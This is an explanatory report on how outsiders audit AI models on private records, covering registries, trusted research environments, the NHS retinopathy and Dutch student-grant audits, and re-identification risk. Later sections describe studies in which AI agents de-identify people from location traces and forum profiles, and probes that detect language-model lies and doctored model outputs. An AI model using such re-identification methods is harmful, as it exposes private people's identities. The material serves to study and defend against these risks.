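# How independent evaluators can test AI models on sensitive data without exposing it

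## Why audits need private records, and how registries let outsiders use them

In an AI audit, an evaluator or auditor (a person or organisation independent of the model's maker) tests an AI model and reports on it. Many audits need only a list of questions with known answers, which anyone can download. Others need records about real people, such as hospital files, decisions on welfare benefits or logs of what users did with a product, and the organisations that hold these records can rarely hand them over. Registries have long had the same problem. A registry is a standing collection of records on a whole population or patient group, which an agency or hospital keeps for administration or research. Medical researchers and statisticians want to analyse the records, but the people in them expect privacy, so registries have developed ways for outsiders to work on the records without taking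 them away.

### A question that public test sets cannot answer

Diabetes can damage the retina (diabetic retinopathy), so the National Health Service (NHS) in England regularly photographs the eyes of people with diabetes to catch the damage before they lose their sight. Several companies sell AI systems that read these photographs. Before buying one, a screening programme would want to know whether it misses more disease in some ethnic groups than in others. Retinal pigmentation varies between groups and may affect image quality, so a system trained mostly on White patients could do worse on other patients.

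Public collections of eye images are little help for audits. *A global review of publicly available datasets for ophthalmological imaging* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found 94 that anyone could download. Of these, 74% came with no information on patients' age, sex or ethnicity, even in summary, and the median collection held images from 50 people. The published evidence on commercial products has similar gaps. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) covered 36 approved products for reading eye images and found that ethnicity was reported for 21% of the datasets used to evaluate them. Little more than a third of the studies were independent of the manufacturer.

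In some fields, public data does include demographic labels. CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, has race labels, and *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) uses them to compare underdiagnosis rates, or how often a model calls patients with disease healthy. But even a well-labeled public test set may have been in the model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found strong evidence of such leakage for roughly half of 31 models.

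The sample must also be large, because proliferative retinopathy, the form of the disease that most threatens sight, appears in only 0.5 to 1% of screening visits. Suppose a system detects 90% of the cases in a sample. With 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that are plausible given the sample) runs from 82.4% to 95.1%, which is too wide to tell a good system from a poor one. With 300 cases, it narrows to between 86.0% and 93.2%. In *Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images*, Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues (2024) used figures like these to calculate that they needed about 200,000 visits to a screening programme in north-east London to get about 300 cases among Black patients, the smallest of the three main ethnic groups there.

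The audit appeared a year later. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) ran eight commercial systems on 1.2 million images from that programme and compared each system's output with the final human grade. None of the makers had used any of these images for training. The table gives results for three of the eight systems and excludes visits whose images the human graders could not grade. Disease is "referable" if it is serious enough to send the patient to a hospital eye service.

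| System | Measure | White | Black | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRISTi 2.0 | Referable disease detected | 91.0% | 83.9% | 86.4% |
| | False alarms | 54.4% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| EyeArt 3.0.0 | Referable disease detected | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| | False alarms | 35.8% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| Retmarker | Referable disease detected | 87.6% | 80.3% | 82.8% |
| | False alarms | 32.5% | 23.6% | 19.4% |

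DRISTi and Retmarker flagged Black patients less often than White patients, whether or not they had referable disease, while EyeArt flagged Black patients more often. The NHS expects its human graders to detect more than 85% of referable disease. DRISTi met that standard overall, at 87.2%, but not for Black patients, which the overall figure alone would have hidden. The gaps come from the milder end of referable disease, however. For the severe grades, each system's detection rate typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups, and Rudnicka and colleagues saw no systematic bias by ethnicity. Buyers need to know both that the gaps exist and that they come from milder disease, and finding out either required patients' records.

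### Four parties and their fears

The people in the data, who usually have the least say in how it is used, have the most to lose. Data holders normally strip names and other direct identifiers from records before anyone analyses them, but what remains can still identify a person. Re-identification means working out whom a de-identified record describes, for instance from an unusual diagnosis combined with an age and treatment date. HDR UK's *Trusted Research Environments* warns that the risk grows as data holders link more datasets together.

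The data holder is the body legally responsible for the records (a London hospital trust in the eye-screening audit). It is accountable for any leak, and it depends on patients remaining willing to let it keep and use their data.

The model owner controls the model under test and fears both theft and a bad verdict. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, take a very large investment to create, and anyone who copies them has the model. The eye-screening team invited 25 vendors and eight took part. Vendors' reasons for withdrawing included doubt that their system would perform well on the data, so the published comparison covers only vendors that were willing to be tested.

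Evaluators worry that an audit will be rigged or useless. If test material leaks, the model owner can train on it, deliberately or accidentally, and later scores mean little. A company can also choose what to submit. Trask and colleagues describe a frontier laboratory that tried 27 private variants of its models on a public leaderboard and published the best. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". It also notes that developers who let assessors see non-public information can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

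These fears conflict. The evaluator wants to keep the right answers from the model owner, the model owner wants to keep the weights from the evaluator, and the data holder would prefer that neither of them saw the records. Sometimes one organization has two of these roles. For example, a company that runs a chatbot holds both the model and the logs of its users' conversations, so an evaluator who wants to study real use has to ask that company for both.

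### The Five Safes

Registries commonly use a framework called the Five Safes to decide on access. Each "safe" is a question about the proposed use. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, trace it to 2003, when the UK's Office for National Statistics was planning a facility for academics to analyse confidential data. Statistical agencies in other countries, including Canada and New Zealand, now use the framework to describe their own facilities.

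*Safe projects* means that the use of the data is lawful, ethical and worthwhile. Testing eight systems for a health service that may buy one clearly meets this standard. If a vendor asked for the same images to improve its own product, that would be a different project, and the data holder could refuse it without being inconsistent.

*Safe people* concerns whether users have the skills and training to handle confidential data and are likely to follow the rules. Many secure facilities require users to sign a promise not to re-identify anyone. For an audit, a data holder might accept the evaluator's statisticians on these terms but refuse an account to engineers from the company whose model is being tested.

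Under *safe data*, the data holder considers how much detail the project needs. The London clinical team removed personal identifiers and embedded technical information from the eye image files. It kept ethnicity, age and a measure of neighbourhood deprivation because the audit could not be done without them.

*Safe settings* covers where the work happens and the technical barriers around it. The eye-screening systems ran offline on a server at the hospital trust. The human grades were stored separately so that a vendor's software could not look up the right answers.

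*Safe outputs* concerns what the results reveal. A detection rate calculated over 34,000 visits by Black patients identifies nobody, but a row for patients under 30 with proliferative disease in a small ethnic group might describe one person. A neighbour who knew that she attended the clinic could then learn her diagnosis from that row.

Green and Ritchie treat the Five Safes as scales that a data holder can adjust, so long as the combination is sound. The name misleads people into thinking that an arrangement must score well on all five. When a file is on the open internet, nobody controls the users or the setting, so all the protection has to come from anonymising the data. In a secure facility with vetted projects, trained users and checks on every result, the data can stay close to their original detail. Green and Ritchie therefore call it meaningless for an organisation to declare itself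 "Five Safes compliant".

The framework addresses the concerns of data holders and the people in the data, but none of its five "safes" covers two other risks in AI audits: that someone steals the model, or that the verdict is dishonest. A registry could satisfy all five, so meeting them doesn't guarantee that an audit it hosts is worth anything.

### Three tools

The Five Safes are a way of thinking about access. In practice registries rely on three tools, often in combination.

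A trusted research environment (TRE) is a controlled computing system where approved people analyse records that may not leave it. Some British services call it a "secure data environment" or "data safe haven". HSC Business Services Organisation's *Secure Data Environments*, a guide from Northern Ireland's health service, lists the same core features for all three, including a public-interest review of each application and a ban on exporting the detailed data. An evaluator in a TRE can usually look at individual records, so if a model fails on a batch of images, she can open them and see, for example, that they are all blurred.

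With remote execution, the evaluator doesn't see the real records. She sends code to the data holder, the code runs on the records, and only approved results come back. She writes and debugs the code on mock data, which are invented records with the same structure as the real ones. Fewer people see the records this way, but problems such as blurred images are harder to discover. The results can also still pose risks, and Green and Ritchie describe a disagreement about how to address them. Some researchers found risks in the outputs of such systems and proposed restricting the outputs, while Ritchie has argued that the problem lies with the users and that controls on people might work better.

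Output checking means reviewing every result before it is released, so that it doesn't reveal facts about individuals. OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing English patients' NHS records, does this in two stages. According to its *Releasing research outputs from the Level 4 server*, researchers first apply disclosure controls to their own results, and trained checkers then review them.

### Three situations

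The tools an audit needs depend on who may see what. The simplest arrangement is to bring the model to the data. The eye-screening vendors packaged their systems as self-contained software, which the research team installed in a TRE beside the images. Non-disclosure agreements protected the sample images that vendors received for testing and, where a vendor asked, the software. This arrangement works when the model owner is willing to share a copy and the data holder is willing to accept it.

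In other cases, the evaluator is not allowed to see the records at all. For example, a welfare agency might be willing to let an outsider check its model for errors that disadvantage single parents, but the law might forbid it to show claimants' files to anyone outside the agency. Remote execution suits this case if the agency already has access to the model or a log of its past decisions.

The hardest audits are those in which both the model and the data must stay secret, because the owner will not release the weights and the evaluator or data holder will not reveal the test material. Trask and colleagues report a pilot that tested a proprietary Google DeepMind model on private safety prompts inside a secure enclave, a hardware-protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Data holders may reasonably ask for more assurance before they send medical records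 the same way, since a leak could harm patients as well as spoil the test.

### Tools built for statistics

Registries developed all this for people who calculate averages and fit regressions. Green and Ritchie limit their account of the Five Safes to research uses such as statistical analysis because, they say, operational uses, including AI modelling, present "different challenges".

The difference is clearest in output checking. A checker can read a table and spot a row with one person in it. Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2021), in *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)*, point out that nobody can read a trained model that way, although it may contain personal data. The danger is memorisation, which happens when a model retains particular training records in a way that lets someone detect or recover them. Jefferson and colleagues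 interviewed 14 British and six international TREs and found no mature process for checking models. Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, still judge traditional disclosure control inadequate for AI and propose 28 practical steps to supplement it. DARE UK, a British programme that develops common TRE standards, describes a project in the east of England that is piloting software to check trained models before release.

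Most of this work concerns researchers who train a model inside a TRE and want to take it out. In an audit, a finished model is brought in and only scores need to leave. That removes much of the memorisation problem, as long as the model does not learn from the records during the test and nobody takes out a copy that has stored them. But the data holder must admit a large piece of someone else's software that its staff cannot inspect, which statistical research seldom required. Some data holders refuse. UK LLC, the UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration, runs a TRE for data from long-term population studies, and its May 2026 policy forbids researchers from bringing in any pre-trained model or taking any model out. UK LLC says it will probably widen what researchers may bring in as the risks become clearer, but under the present rule an audit like the one in north-east London could not take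 place there.

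## Deciding which data the audit question requires

An evaluator has to decide what data to ask for before she applies to a data holder. Asking for too much exposes people needlessly and gives the data holder a good reason to refuse, but if she asks for too little, she may get a wrong answer and not know it. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) points out that European data protection law addresses both mistakes by requiring personal data to be adequate for its purpose and limited to what is necessary for it.

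### Three levels of access

Zaccour and colleagues sort audits of decision-making models by what the evaluator receives. At the lowest level, the evaluator gets only totals for each group, usually in a confusion matrix, a table that counts a model's right and wrong predictions by type. For a model that detects benefit fraud, the table has four cells: fraudulent claims flagged, fraudulent claims missed, honest claims flagged and honest claims left alone. With one table for women and one for men, the evaluator can compare how often the model wrongly flags honest claims from each group. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used this kind of data in 2021 to investigate the tax administration's fraud model for childcare allowances. The institute could not query the model and saw none of its input data, but its figures served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination.

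At the next level, the evaluator gets individual records with the model's outputs, or runs the model on the records herself. The news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to get such records for its 2016 examination of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for the American criminal justice system.

Sometimes the evaluator gets individual records but no outputs, because the model owner won't cooperate. If she knows what type of model it is and how the owner configured it, she can train a copy and test that. La Quadrature du Net, a French non-profit, did something similar in 2023 with the family allowance fund's fraud model, but it had no real records and tested its copy on invented claimants.

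The audit question usually settles which level she needs.

| Audit question | Least access that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the model flag one group more often than another? | Numbers of people flagged and not flagged in each group |
| Does it make more mistakes about one group? | A confusion matrix for each group, which requires the true outcomes |
| Which cases or characteristics account for a gap? | Individual records with the model's outputs |
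| Would the decision change if one detail of a record were different? | Individual records and the ability to run the model on altered copies |
| How does a model behave if its owner will neither run it nor share its outputs? | Individual records and enough knowledge of the model to train a copy |

Totals are the easiest data to obtain but the least flexible. An evaluator who asks for totals by sex cannot later split them by age, so she has to plan every comparison in advance.

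### How many people

Suppose a model flags 12% of the people in one group and 9% in another, and the evaluator has 500 records from each. The 95% margin of error on the 3-point difference is 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/500 + 0.09 × 0.91/500), or about 3.8 percentage points. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.8 to 6.8 points, so the evaluator can't conclude that the model treats the groups differently. With 5,000 records from each group and the same rates, the margin falls to about 1.2 points, which is small enough to establish a difference.

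She doesn't need quite that many. With about 800 per group, the margin of error equals the 3-point gap, so she would miss a real difference of that size about half the time. About 1,600 per group would give her an 80% chance of detecting it.

Extra records from the larger group do little to make up for having few from the smaller one. If she has 5,000 people from the group with the 9% rate but only 500 from the other, the margin is about 3 points, barely better than before. She should start from the smallest group she wants to report on, as the eye-screening team did. Only some of that group's members count toward each error rate, because false accusations are measured among honest people and missed fraud among fraudsters, who may be few.

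### What damaged data does to the answer

Data holders often supply part of a file, drop columns to protect privacy or add noise to the totals. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits on two public datasets to find out how much of this an evaluator can tolerate. One dataset describes 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia between 2013 and 2015, and the model predicted who would reoffend within three years. The other covers 221,702 low-income residents of New York State from 2015 to 2018, and the model predicted who had public health insurance. The simulated audits tested whether each model treated White people differently from Black people or, in the health data, from Black and Native American people.

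The team trained each model on 70% of the records and audited it on the remaining 30%, over 100 random splits. It treated the range of results on this intact data as the correct answer. Both models had fairly small racial gaps, so the team also created versions with a large gap by reassigning 95% of the people with positive predictions to the disadvantaged group. It then degraded the audit data in five ways: noise in the totals, smaller samples, missing predictors (the columns a model uses), values missing for the disadvantaged group only, and synthetic records in place of real ones.

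Differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise so that no one person's record changes a result by much, did little harm. A smaller privacy budget (ε) means more noise. With more than 5,000 people, noisy confusion matrices gave reliable comparisons even at ε = 0.05, but with 1,000 people, ε had to be about 0.5 or higher. Sample size matters because the noise does not grow with it. The noise shifts each count by 1/ε people on average, which is two people at ε = 0.5 and 20 at ε = 0.05. An error of 20 people is less than 1% of a cell of 3,000 but a third of a cell of 60.

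Small samples were a bigger risk because estimates from fewer than 1,000 records varied widely. In one case, the parole model actually disadvantaged Black people by 7 percentage points, but more than 10% of 1,000-record samples and a quarter of 500-record samples showed it disadvantaging White people instead.

If the data holder supplies the model's stored outputs, the evaluator can compare groups without the predictors. If she has to run the model on the records she receives, missing predictors matter, because the model will make different predictions from incomplete records than it made in use. Estimates for the parole model became unreliable once five to seven of its less important predictors were missing, and for the health model after only two or three. Losing one important predictor could be enough to make the estimates misleading. In the versions with a large gap between groups, the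 missing columns made the gap look smaller, so the error favoured the model owner. Without a list of the model's predictors, the evaluator cannot tell that one is missing.

To test missing values, the team deleted entries from the five most important predictors, only for the disadvantaged group. With 1% of the values missing, 72% of estimates still fell within the range obtained from complete data when the auditor could use the real model, and 25% did when she had to train a copy. An estimate can fall outside that range and still support the right conclusion, so these figures overstate the harm to the verdict. With the real model, missing values made a gap appear where none existed and made a large gap look smaller.

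Training a copy also uses up records. When the same number of records was left for testing, the copy gave results about as reliable as those from the original, but the parole audit needed roughly 160% more data to reach that reliability. The simulation also assumed that the auditor knew the model's exact type and settings, which an uncooperative owner is unlikely to reveal.

These results come from an easy case, in which the models gave yes-or-no answers, there were only two groups, and the auditor knew everyone's race and true outcome. Zaccour and colleagues expect audits to need better data if a model sorts people into several categories, or if the groups combine characteristics such as race and age. They put the minimum at several hundred people per group, even when the data is complete. They tested each kind of damage separately, and think a dataset with several kinds would probably be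 unusable.

### Why synthetic records hide disparities

Synthetic data are artificial records generated to imitate the statistics of real ones. They give the evaluator individual rows to analyse without describing any real person, but they performed badly in the simulations. Zaccour and colleagues tried four generators. Records from one of them, PrivBayes, indicated equal treatment every time, whether the model's real gap was small or large. Records from the other three showed only part of the gap. When the gap was large, fewer than 1% of the estimates from any generator fell within the right range.

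A synthetic data generator reproduces the common patterns in its source data but tends to drop unusual records, which more often belong to minorities. Random noise also weakens the links between columns. A fairness audit depends on the link between a person's group and the model's output. The generator usually cannot learn that link directly, because the source data does not include the outputs of a model the evaluator has not yet tested.

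Yuan and Wang (2025) take a more favourable view of synthetic data in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*. Their generator counts how often each value occurs, alone and in selected pairs, adds noise to the counts and builds records to match. They report that, for every model, fairness measures on synthetic data differed from those on real data by less than 0.1 on average, and conclude that synthetic data is a good approximation.

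But most of the real gaps were below 0.2, so an average error of that size can hide them. On US census data, one model predicted high incomes for men and women at rates that differed by 19.3 percentage points. On the synthetic version the difference was 1.1 points, so an auditor would have cleared the model. The error can also exaggerate a gap. On the COMPAS data, the gap between men's and women's false alarm rates grew from 2.5 points to 8.0. Yuan and Wang found that results improved if the auditor set the generator to preserve the link between sex and the true outcome, but this helps only with comparisons the auditor has thought of beforehand.

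*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) reports better results on a different problem, in which no single dataset holds both the demographic labels and the model's inputs. The method joins separate datasets that share a variable and generates complete test records from them. Fairness measures on these records came close to those on real data. An evaluator could not safely assume the same for a new model, because she could confirm it only by comparing the results with those from the real records. The data holder could run that comparison for her, but it might as well give her the real totals instead. Synthetic records can therefore serve as mock data, but not as the basis for a verdict.

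### More records or more of the model

An evaluator can also ask for more than the model's answers, such as the scores behind them or the intermediate values computed in its hidden layers. Model owners resist this because it may expose trade secrets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, late November 2026) measured how far one kind of resource can replace another.

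In one study, researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks. They varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries it could use and how large it was, and ran each combination 64 times. "Data" in this study means the number of queries rather than private records. But when an evaluator tests a model on real people, each new query needs another record.

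In the fairness task, the probe had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. The team trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of many sizes on artificial data. Going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points for all but the smallest probes. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, whereas access to the model's internals cut it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain everything the evaluator needs.

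Results were quite different for detecting manipulation, where a dishonest developer received a query but returned the model's response to a similar input that gave the opposite answer. A probe given only the final answers did no better than guessing, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the model's raw score raised this by 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output by another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but mainly when the probe had access to the model's internals.

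The last task was to tell whether replies from four open-weight large language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, were lies. Access to one hidden layer gave most of the benefit. Probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with one layer and 100 transcripts, and 0.98 with one layer and 3,000 transcripts. But the probes had learned to detect one kind of lie, and on other kinds their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. Extra transcripts sometimes lowered the score on those other kinds.

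The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each, and the lies came from a benchmark, so the exact trade-offs will not carry over to other audits, but the broad difference between the tasks probably will. An evaluator who wants to compare error rates should ask for more records and usually doesn't need access to the model's internals. If she suspects that the owner is doctoring the answers, collecting more of them won't help. The same is true of totals that a model owner compiles by itself. Zaccour and colleagues warn of organisations "faking fairness" by manipulating data before they share it.

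### The Dutch student-grant audit

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant, worth about €200 more a month according to DutchNews.nl (2024). From 2012 to 2023, the Education Executive Agency (DUO) used an algorithm to look for students who claimed the larger grant but lived at home. The algorithm was a short set of rules that scored students on type of education, age and distance to their parents' address. Young vocational students registered close to their parents scored highest. Staff then went through the list of scored students and chose whom to check, usually with a home visit.

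In 2023 journalists asked lawyers about the students they were defending against the agency. Of the 376 students, 367 had a migration background, according to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation. That was alarming, but students with lawyers are not a random sample, and the figure could not show whether the algorithm, the staff or something else was responsible. The agency commissioned the foundation to investigate.

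The agency held no data on its students' origins. The consultancy PwC, which the education ministry had hired for a separate inquiry, used migration statistics by postcode instead, but these describe neighbourhoods rather than the students whom inspectors visited. PwC concluded that the system had discriminated indirectly, and the government apologised in March 2024. Nobody could yet measure the disparity directly or say at which step it arose.

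Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, had the missing information. The agency sent it the student files, which the office linked to the countries where students and their parents were born. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports that the auditors requested the origins of students in 1,401 groups, defined by characteristics such as education, age, distance, risk category and the result of a home visit. The office released only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld results for the smallest groups. The auditors never learned the origin of any individual student among the more than 300,000 in the data.

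The main analysis covered all 248,650 students who received the larger grant on 1 February 2014. Of these students, 22% had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent was born outside Europe. Among the 2,810 students selected for a check, 63.2% had such a background. The table compares students with a non-European background with students of Dutch origin.

| Step in 2014 | Likelihood compared with students of Dutch origin |
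|---|---|
| The algorithm rated the student high risk | 2.0 times |
| Staff selected the student for a check | 6.2 times |
| The student had a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times |

An audit of the algorithm alone would have missed most of this. Even among students the algorithm rated high risk, staff selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and suggested that their instructions could have caused the disparity. For instance, inspectors did not visit student housing.

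The totals also showed how rules that never mentioned origin could have this effect. Students with a non-European background made up 63.3% of those in the lowest tier of vocational education but 13.2% of those at university. They were 42.1% of the students who lived in a different postcode from their parents but within a kilometre of them, and 11.1% of those who lived more than 50 kilometres away.

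Because the tables covered every recipient, the main comparison had no sampling error. In 2019 the algorithm rated students with a non-European background high risk 0.9 times as often as students of Dutch origin. That apparent improvement left out many migrants, whom the agency had placed in a separate "unknown" category because it had no address for their parents. Children of migrants were still over-represented among the high-risk students. Rounding also made percentages for the smallest groups imprecise. That year staff selected 40 students from the "unknown" category, 75% of them with a non-European background. If that means 30 out of 40, both rounded to the nearest ten, the true share could be anywhere from 57% to 97%.

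The totals also could not show whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often. These students made up 86.3% of those caught in 2014, but the agency had looked for misuse mostly among them. A random sample would have allowed a fair comparison, but the agency's was too small.

The new figures mattered even after the apology. The minister told parliament that the bias was "even more pronounced than we thought", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The government announced €61 million in compensation. In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority found that the agency had violated European data protection law, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) called the profiling both racial and socio-economic discrimination. The matter was still open in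 June 2026, when the education ministry's report to parliament, *Stand van de Uitvoering OCW 2026*, gave an update on the agency's revision of its past checks.

### Auditing without demographic data

Few evaluators have a national statistics office that can link records for them. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) went back to the student-grant data to see what they could have found without any information on origin.

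The team used a clustering method, which sorts records into groups that aren't defined in advance. It starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which the risk ratings vary most, stopping before the clusters become too small. The team ran it on 80% of the 214,599 students from 2014 with a known risk category. They kept the other 20% to test whether the differences were real, because a method that searches for differences will find some by chance.

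The method found three clusters of students. The algorithm had rated 50% of the students in one cluster as high risk, compared with 19% and 3% in the other two. That cluster held 16% of the students, who were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. Holstege and colleagues then used the totals from Statistics Netherlands to estimate that 41% of this cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% of the other two.

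That is encouraging, but the test was easy. The algorithm used only three characteristics, and the method clustered students on the same three, so it was bound to recover something like the algorithm's own rules. Without the official totals, the auditors would have learned only that the agency suspected vocational students who lived near their parents, which anyone could have read in the rules. The totals showed that these students disproportionately came from migrant families. This analysis also covered only the algorithm's ratings, while the larger disparity arose when staff chose whom to check.

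Holstege and colleagues accept that clustering cannot establish discrimination and offer it as a starting point for human experts. It is most useful when an evaluator has outputs but no demographic data and must decide whether to ask for the two to be linked. If a cluster has an unusually high rate of suspicion, she has a reason to ask and knows which breakdowns to request.

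## Estimating how easily people in the data could be recognised

The more detail an evaluator asks for, the easier it becomes to recognise the people in the data, even without their names. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, sex and date of birth together single out 87% of Americans. She also found the Massachusetts governor's medical records in a dataset without names by comparing it with public records (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, *Paradox of De-identification*, 2026). Before agreeing to an audit, a data holder has to estimate how many people match the facts an outsider might already know.

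### Counting the people who match

A record is unique if no other record in the dataset has the same values in the columns an outsider might know about. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record shares those values with at least k − 1 others. If k is 11, an outsider who finds the right group of records has at best a 1 in 11 chance of picking the right person. Some authorities use thresholds close to this. The US agency that runs Medicare hides any count below 11 patients, a rule that *PrivMeSA* (2026) borrows to measure what medical AI agents reveal about patients. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) cites a risk threshold of 0.09, or about 1 in 11, from Ontario's privacy commissioner.

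Consider a health study with 500,000 participants, spread evenly over 30 birth years, 12 birth months and two sexes. This gives 720 groups of about 694 people each, so birth month, birth year and sex alone would not single anyone out. Now suppose that 1 participant in 100 had a certain operation during a ten-year period. About seven people in each group had it, on any of some 3,650 dates. For a woman who had the operation, the expected number of others in her group with the same operation date is 7/3,650, or about 0.002. Someone who knows her birth month and year and the date of her operation will almost certainly find exactly one matching record.

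Real operations cluster on weekdays and at certain ages, so the true number of matches would be higher, but even ten times as many would leave nearly everyone unique.

A person who is unique in the dataset may still match other people in the population. Suppose the study recruited 1 in 20 people of these ages in the country. The table shows how many other people would match the woman, depending on what the outsider knows besides her sex and type of operation.

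| What the outsider knows | Expected others in the dataset | Chance that she is unique in the dataset | Expected others in the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth month and year, operation date | 0.002 | 99.8% | 0.04 |
| Birth month and year, operation month | 0.06 | 94% | 1.2 |
| Birth month and year, operation year | 0.7 | 50% | 14 |
| Birth year, operation year | 8 | Under 0.1% | 167 |

In the second row, she is probably the only match in the dataset, but about one other person in the country also matches. An outsider who finds the record can't be sure it is hers unless he knows she took part in the study. A colleague who has heard her mention taking part can identify her if only one record in the dataset matches.

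The example also shows that k depends on the data holder's guess about what outsiders know, which is a weakness of k-anonymity. If the data holder counts only birth month, birth year and sex, k is in the hundreds, but adding the operation date reduces k to 1 for nearly everyone who had the operation. A high k can also fail to protect a secret. If all 11 matching people have the same diagnosis, an outsider learns it without working out which record is whose.

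### The Guardian's test

UK Biobank holds health, genetic and lifestyle data on half a million British volunteers. In March 2026 the Guardian reported that researchers had accidentally put some of this data online, and the newspaper tested whether a participant could be found in it. One volunteer gave a reporter her month and year of birth and details of a major operation, which were enough for the reporter to pinpoint her hospital diagnoses, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026).

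In a message to participants, UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins (2026), replied that the volunteer had chosen to supply the information and that there was "no evidence of any of you being unwillingly identified". Collins accepted that the possibility of identification can never be completely removed, but said that an intruder would need specific, matching information from another source. In June, an oversight committee at UK Biobank (2026) also reported no known case of anyone identifying a participant without their cooperation.

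The test involved one person, so it cannot show how many participants are at risk or whether anyone has tried to find them. But it shows that two facts can be enough to find a person's record. The reporter learned those facts because the volunteer cooperated, but her cooperation did not affect how easily they led to her record. Relatives, colleagues and anyone who reads a social media post about an operation may know as much.

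UK Biobank's reply is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who recognised a neighbour's record would have little reason to report it. The absence of known cases is mostly evidence against large, public abuses. Lord Tarassenko, a participant who led a study using the data, told the House of Lords that the risk was very low but not zero, according to Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026). That could well be true for a stranger looking for an average participant but quite wrong for a former spouse looking for their ex-partner's record. The oversight committee complained of "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" in research on the risk, and proposed a new study that would take the latest AI models into account.

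Rocher and Morley's April 2026 editorial, *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, points to guidance from the UK's data protection regulator that treats records as personal data if someone could re-identify them using public sources and standard investigative techniques, even if no one is known to have done so.

### From hand matching to AI agents

Researchers have known for decades that apparently harmless data can identify people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) gives two well-known examples. In one, researchers linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. In the other, knowing where someone was at four points in time was enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset.

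Fewer attacks on health data have been published. A review cited in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) found only six. Just one of these targeted data de-identified to a recognised standard, and it re-identified about 1 record in 7,700.

The number may be small partly because attacks took skill and time. In 2007 a researcher used two weeks of location data from each of 172 drivers to find their homes, looked up the addresses in a free directory and correctly named about 5% of the drivers. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) gave AI agents a similar task in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*. The researchers recruited 43 people in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone locations around each person's real home and workplace. The agents worked out which cluster of points was the home and which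 was the workplace, found the addresses, and searched directories, social media and employers' websites for someone who matched both.

The agents named 19 people and were right about 18, taking an average of 17 minutes and costing an average of $2.24 per person. Thees and colleagues judged that a manual web search could have identified only 25 of the 43, so the agents found 72% of those who could be found. The sample was small and not random, and a registry that releases no locations would not be open to this attack. At $2.24 per person, though, an attacker could afford to try to identify thousands of people.

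Lermen and colleagues found a similar result with online profiles. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. For $1 to $4 per profile, an AI agent correctly named 226 of them and wrongly named 25. These users evidently weren't trying to hide, so the success rate would probably be lower for others.

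AI also identifies more people than the older matching method when data is sparse. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that in the Netflix case, agents given the fewest ratings identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for the older method.

None of these experiments attacked a registry's tables. An outsider who already knows a woman's birth month and operation date can find her record in such a table with a simple search, without AI. The danger is that AI agents can collect facts like these about many people with little effort. A data holder that relied on the effort this took has less protection than it used to.

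### Free text

Clinical notes are harder to assess than tables. In a table, the data holder can count how many people share each combination of values, but notes vary in which facts they contain, and a person or program must read them to find out which. Ford and colleagues give the example of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift. Software that removes names and addresses may leave those details in.

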